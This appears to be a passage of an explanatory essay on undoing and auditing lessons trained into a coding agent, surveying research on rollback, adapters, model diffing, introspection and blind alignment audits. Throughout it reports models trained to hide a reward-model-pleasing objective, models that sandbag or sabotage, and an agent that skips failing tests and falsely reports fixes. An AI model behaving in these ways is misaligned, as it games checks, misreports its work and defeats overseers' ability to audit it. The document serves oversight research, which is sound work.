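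Most experiments on emergent misalignment use hundreds or thousands of deliberately bad examples, so one bad line is unlikely to make a coding agent broadly misaligned. A more realistic worry is that the agent will learn a bad habit that appears only under certain conditions, since distilling a lesson can easily produce enough examples to create one.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A team can remove the lesson from the weights by restoring a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the lesson was trained in. The team then has to repeat all later training with a corrected playbook and rerun the tests that followed. Repeating the training takes less than a day in a project as small as the one by Alakuijala and colleagues. It takes far longer for a model that has since learned hundreds of other lessons, and it is impossible unless someone kept both the checkpoint and the data.

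The habit can return through the training data, so the team should generate new trajectories with the corrected lesson instead of just deleting the ones that look bad. It should also look for text the faulty agent wrote, including later playbook entries, before reusing any of it.

One retraining run is not enough to judge the result. When Dang and colleagues removed the one trajectory their second filter had flagged and trained again, one student's rate of destructive plans rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing a destructive example probably didn't cause that rise, so it shows how much results can vary between runs.

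### Keeping lessons in detachable adapters

A team can make lessons easier to remove by storing them outside the main weights. One way is a LoRA adapter, which changes a layer's weights W to

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

where A and B are small matrices, r is their size, and α sets the adapter's strength. Setting α to 0 restores the original model exactly.

Usually, each adapter needs its own training, as in *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026), which trains one adapter per skill. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) and *LatentSkill* (2026) instead use a hypernetwork, a model that reads text and outputs an adapter's weights. Doc-to-LoRA does this for documents and LatentSkill for agents' skills. With a hypernetwork, the team can correct a lesson by editing its text and generating a new adapter.

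On familiar household tasks in ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded 43.6% of the time without skills, 52.9% with a skill in its prompt and 74.3% with the LatentSkill adapter. The adapter had an advantage in this comparison because the hypernetwork had also trained on successful trajectories. But ordinary fine-tuning on those trajectories, with the skill still in the prompt, reached only 53.6%.

Training the hypernetwork took a lot of data and compute. It used about 171,000 skill documents and 737 trajectories from a stronger model, with ten passes through each set on eight GPUs. Adapters are also sensitive to strength. Raising α from 0.6 to 1.2 cut the success rate from 74.3% to 22.9%, well below the untrained model. Adding two adapters didn't reliably combine their skills, so it isn't safe to turn a playbook of fifty lessons into fifty always-on adapters. If the agent loads them only when needed,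 it again has to choose the right one.

Removing an adapter removes its lesson from the model, but not from the hypernetwork. If the hypernetwork's training trajectories contained a bad habit, every adapter it generates could carry it. Nobody has tested this with LatentSkill. The evidence for very large models is even more limited. *Internalizer* (2026) generates adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters, but the published test measures how well the model reproduces a document, not whether it follows one.

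### Training against the behaviour

The team could also leave the old training in place and add examples in which the agent investigates failing tests instead of skipping them. Very few examples can be enough. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead brought the score to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The corrections should therefore cover the bad behaviour itself.

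*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, gives reason for caution about rapid recovery. The researchers first saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

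Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The second round of training reduced misaligned answers to about 0.1% on standard questions and 0.41% when the prompt resembled the code data. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) report in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that narrow unlearning, which trains a model to forget something specific, can itself cause emergent misalignment.

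### Overriding the lesson in the prompt

The quickest remedy is an instruction such as "Never skip a failing test without asking." It takes one line and works from the next session, if the agent obeys it. Dang and colleagues' student models usually obeyed. When the prompt forbade destructive actions, they chose one in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every condition, although one condition reached 14.1%. OpenAI used this remedy for the goblin language. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so it told its coding agent Codex to avoid such language.

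Telling the agent not to follow a wrong lesson leaves the habit in the weights, so it returns whenever that instruction is missing. In some cases, the instruction could trigger the habit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction in the prompt to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but some did when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because the wording resembled the training prompt. Distillation that removes the lesson from every student prompt should avoid this particular problem. A team that leaves the lesson in some training prompts, as Alakuijala and colleagues did, should check for it.

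### What to do about the skipped test

The team should immediately add the overriding instruction and a hook that blocks the agent from marking tests as skipped. It should then retrain from a recent checkpoint if it has one. Otherwise, it can train on corrected examples of the agent both skipping tests for good reasons and investigating tests that exposed real faults. New lessons whose value is still uncertain can stay in the playbook or an adapter.

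The team should then test the agent without the instruction or the hook, and count skipped tests, false reports of success and failed repairs separately. Half of the bug reports should resemble the web shop's, with similar file names and wording, and half should come from unrelated projects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate can hide which behaviours have changed, or make a loss of ability look like bad conduct. An agent that reports fewer fixes after the correction may have become less capable, or it may have stopped hiding the bugs it could never fix.

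## Reading a lesson back out of a trained model

The team that taught its agent to skip tests could trace the fault because it still had the playbook. Suppose another company buys the web shop and gets the model's weights, but the playbook is missing, or someone has edited it and nobody knows what it said before. The buyer wants to know which lessons the model has internalised, but it can't run a behavioural test for each rule because it doesn't know the rules.

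The buyer could ask the model, compare it with an earlier version, or bring in auditors who search without knowing what they are looking for.

### Asking the model

A distilled model may never have seen its rule in words. Even so, models can sometimes describe habits that their training data showed but never stated, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). A model they fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, described its code as insecure. *Looking Inward* (2024) had already reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour adjust those predictions when the behaviour changes.

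The buyer could therefore ask the coding agent what it does when a test keeps failing. This is easy, but the answer is weak evidence of what the agent actually does. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted habits in Qwen3 models and then asked the models about them. The models described the habits correctly less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. The agent might also claim to investigate every failing test only because most programming advice recommends it.

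How readily a model reports a learned habit depends a lot on how it was trained. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users. Many of these models readily admitted the behaviour, so the researchers trained them not to. Even then, models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it admitted it more often than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Distilling a playbook from trajectories with the lessons removed is also training on demonstrations. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on business policies got worse at answering questions about a policy as it got better at following it.

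### Training a model to report what changed

Questions work better if someone first trains the model to answer them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, do this with fine-tuned models whose changes they already know:

1. Choose a habit, such as mentioning basketball, and fine-tune a copy of the original model to show it.
2. Repeat this for thousands of other habits, storing each change as a small LoRA adapter.
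3. Train one more adapter, shared by all the copies, so that any copy with this adapter attached names its own habit when asked.
4. Attach the shared adapter to a copy with an unknown habit and ask the same question.

In their main test, each model mentioned a certain topic only if the prompt began with a code containing three particular digits. The researchers trained the shared adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. They trained another adapter on models that had learned invented news stories, and asked it for the headline. The table gives the average accuracy of the answers for Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 1 to 5.

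| Adapter attached | Favourite topic | News headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter did its own job very well but did the other very poorly. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three digits that set off the habit, but these adapters failed on all 100 test models for each of the five original models. The researchers suspect that working out what triggers a behaviour is harder than naming the behaviour.

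Shenoy and colleagues got much broader results with a larger model, more varied habits and a final stage that trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to false ones. They gave the adapter to an AI investigator, which had ten guesses at each AuditBench model's behaviour and succeeded in 59% of runs. They report 53% for the best rival tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%, almost the same as the adapter's result, for a tool that has another model write many openings for the target model to continue and needs no special adapter.

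The adapter also had trouble identifying the conditions under which a behavior occurs. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on nine models that would answer harmful requests if they were encrypted. In 57.8% of runs, one of the adapter's top five guesses was that the model complied with harmful requests, but the adapter never mentioned the encryption. The names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce. The conditions of a coding agent's lessons mostly appear in bug reports and test output, which training also leaves out of the loss. An adapter might therefore reveal that the agent skips tests, but not that it does so only in projects like the web shop.

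False reports are a bigger problem for an overseer. The adapter often describes habits from its own training set that the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of its answers described that kind of behavior, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't deliberately underperform. Such an answer is therefore about twice as likely if the habit is real. After one such answer, an overseer who had thought the habit 10% likely should think it 19% likely, which is enough reason to test the model but not to conclude that it has the habit.

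All these models had habits that someone planted on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied unintended side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how each one's handling of harmful requests had changed. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. On new models and new kinds of request, their best adapter was right 56.3% of the time for one family of models and 51.9% for another. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 48.4% and 51.0% of the time. Self-report is therefore close to useless, so far, for finding a playbook's unanticipated side effects.

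### Comparing the model before and after training

If the buyer also has the model from before the training, it can look for differences without relying on what the model says about itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the two models' internal activity on text that has nothing to do with the training:

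1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the activity in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. At each position j, average the difference: δⱼ = average of (activity after training − activity before).
3. Translate δⱼ into the tokens that it makes more likely.
4. Add a multiple of δⱼ to the trained model's activity while it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.
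5. Give these results to an AI agent, which guesses what the training was for and can put a few questions to both models.

One model had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist while adding the difference, it wrote about cake instead. Across 33 models, the agent with these results identified the broad purpose of the training 91% of the time using five questions, while an agent without them did so 39% of the time using fifty. The agent with the results got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

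The method works because the training examples all had something in common. A model trained only on texts about cake can lower its loss by favouring cake in every context, and δⱼ captures this constant bias. Adding even a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing in ordinary data is also one of the best ways to prevent forgetting, so a team that takes this precaution makes the lesson harder to read back.

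Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with diluted training by comparing the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. For each token v and each stretch of text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = score after training − score before training

They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 passages, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token is listed. This doesn't require access to the models' internal activity.

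Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model trained to act on 52 invented claims about reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), and the researchers matched tokens to at least a third of the claims. Using Spanish text revealed a claim about Spanish answers that the method had missed with English text, so the result depends on the text given to the models.

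However, Kocher and colleagues had the list of claims when they did the matching. Someone without the list couldn't tell from the word "Kotlin" that the model avoids one particular feature of the language. A lesson about the order of two actions may be even harder to spot this way, because "test" and "edit" would probably rise after any training on bug fixes, whichever came first.

A more direct approach is to compare what the two models write. Pope, Thibodeau and Balaji (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give both models the same prompts, use software to propose differences in plain language, and test each proposal statistically. The method recovered changes they had planted and found unexpected ones in models that had gone through distillation, editing or unlearning, but it can only find differences that the prompts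 bring out. Similar methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) detected one model's harmful advice but missed another model's learned assumption that the user was a woman. They instead found that the second model's answers had become shorter and sometimes repetitive, which was true but unrelated to the purpose of the training.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tries to separate the planted behaviour from such side effects by keeping only the strongest direction in the weight changes. This suits a model with one planted behaviour, but a single direction seems unlikely to represent a whole playbook.

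### Blind audits

The model with 52 claims comes from a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to please reward models and to hide this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it. Kocher and colleagues note that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed.

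Questioning alone does even worse on an open copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained their copy in three stages: on documents about the claims, on answers that exploited them, and on conversations that rewarded concealment. After the first two stages, an automated questioner could get the model to reveal its objective. After the third, it almost never could, even when the researchers told the questioner what the objective was. An overseer with a checkpoint from before the third stage could have questioned that checkpoint instead.

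AI agents can now do some of this auditing. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the original exercise 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and instruments for reading the model's internal activity. Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

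On AuditBench, where the agent couldn't search the training data, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to admit their behaviour. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

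The investigating agents often failed to use good clues. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results, which is similar to what an agent that skips tests does. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for cheating.

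Having the model write the user's messages as well as the assistant's also worked surprisingly well. One model, which gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, produced users who said they worked there. With that clue, the investigator found the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, even for a version trained only on the assistant's side of conversations. The buyer of the web shop could similarly have the coding agent write bug reports and see what kind of project they describe.

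Other audits have had mixed results. In one, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors were right about one model. In January 2026, Anthropic described an audit in which a person working with an AI agent identified all three models built to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two ordinary ones. The three sabotage models had not been trained in concealment. One of them refused an unauthorised request, as a well-behaved model would, but its written reasoning included its aim of sabotage and the question of whether the request was a test.

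### From one quirk to a whole playbook

Most of these experiments planted a single odd behaviour in each model. A playbook with thousands of lessons differs in several ways, nearly all of which make the search harder.

The traces are weaker because no single theme runs through all the data. An audit also counts as a success if one of ten guesses matches the one planted behaviour, but the buyer of the web shop wants the whole list. The model with 52 claims is the closest to a realistic case. Shenoy and colleagues asked the open copy 100 questions with their adapter attached, and its answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from 2 without the adapter. None of the answers mentioned that it was trying to please reward models, the one fact that explained all the others.

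Ordinary lessons are also harder to notice than flattery or chocolate in every recipe. An auditor who sees an agent run a failing test first will take it for competence. Missing a good lesson this way may be harmless, but a subtly bad one, such as rerunning a test until it passes, can also look like competence.

The lowest figures from AuditBench probably understate a buyer's chances of reading a playbook back out of a model, because most teams don't train their agents to hide what they have learned.

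A team can estimate how much its audits miss by planting 20 harmless lessons that resemble the real ones during training, then counting how many an auditor finds without the list. If the auditor finds 7, the audit probably catches between 15% and 59% of lessons like these. The team has to add them alongside the real lessons, not afterwards, because Minder and colleagues found that narrow training at the end stands out even against everything the model learned in chat training.

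### Does a written playbook tell an overseer more?

One could reply that a playbook isn't a complete safeguard either. An agent may ignore it, as the models in *The Compliance Gap* ignored their instructions. The agent also has many habits from its original training that no playbook mentions. Someone who reads the playbook learns what the agent was told but still has to check how it behaves.

This is correct, but a written playbook also gives an overseer hypotheses to test. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis about a model is much easier than coming up with the right one. If the playbook contains the line "If a test keeps failing, skip it", an overseer can give the agent twenty failing tests, delete the line, and give it the same tests again. If the lesson is only in the weights, the overseer has to suspect that the agent skips tests before checking for it, and can't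 delete the lesson to see whether it was the cause.

Most of that advantage remains after training if the team keeps the file. The original text isn't proof of what the weights now contain, but it gives an overseer a list of things to check instead of an open-ended search. An overseer who distrusts the list can use the audit to look for what might be missing from it.

### Records worth keeping

The most useful record is the lessons themselves, in the exact wording from the teacher's prompt. Each should have a number, a date, its source, its conditions and its test results. The record should also include rejected lessons and why they were rejected, since an agent may rediscover a bad one. The team should keep a copy where the agent can't edit it.

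Each training example should carry the number of the lesson that produced it. Goel and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data is often unavailable or too large to inspect. With the numbers, the buyer of the web shop could find the few hundred trajectories behind one lesson and see that the agent marks tests as skipped in them. The record should also name the teacher model and describe the filters, because Dang and colleagues showed that a teacher's destructive habit can pass to a student model through trajectories that never show it.

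The team should save a checkpoint before and after each round of training and record the order of the rounds. Methods that compare two models need the earlier one, and an earlier checkpoint may answer questions that a later one doesn't answer directly. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, so fifty rounds would fill 7 terabytes. If each round trains only a LoRA adapter, the team can store the original model once and keep the adapters, which are far smaller.
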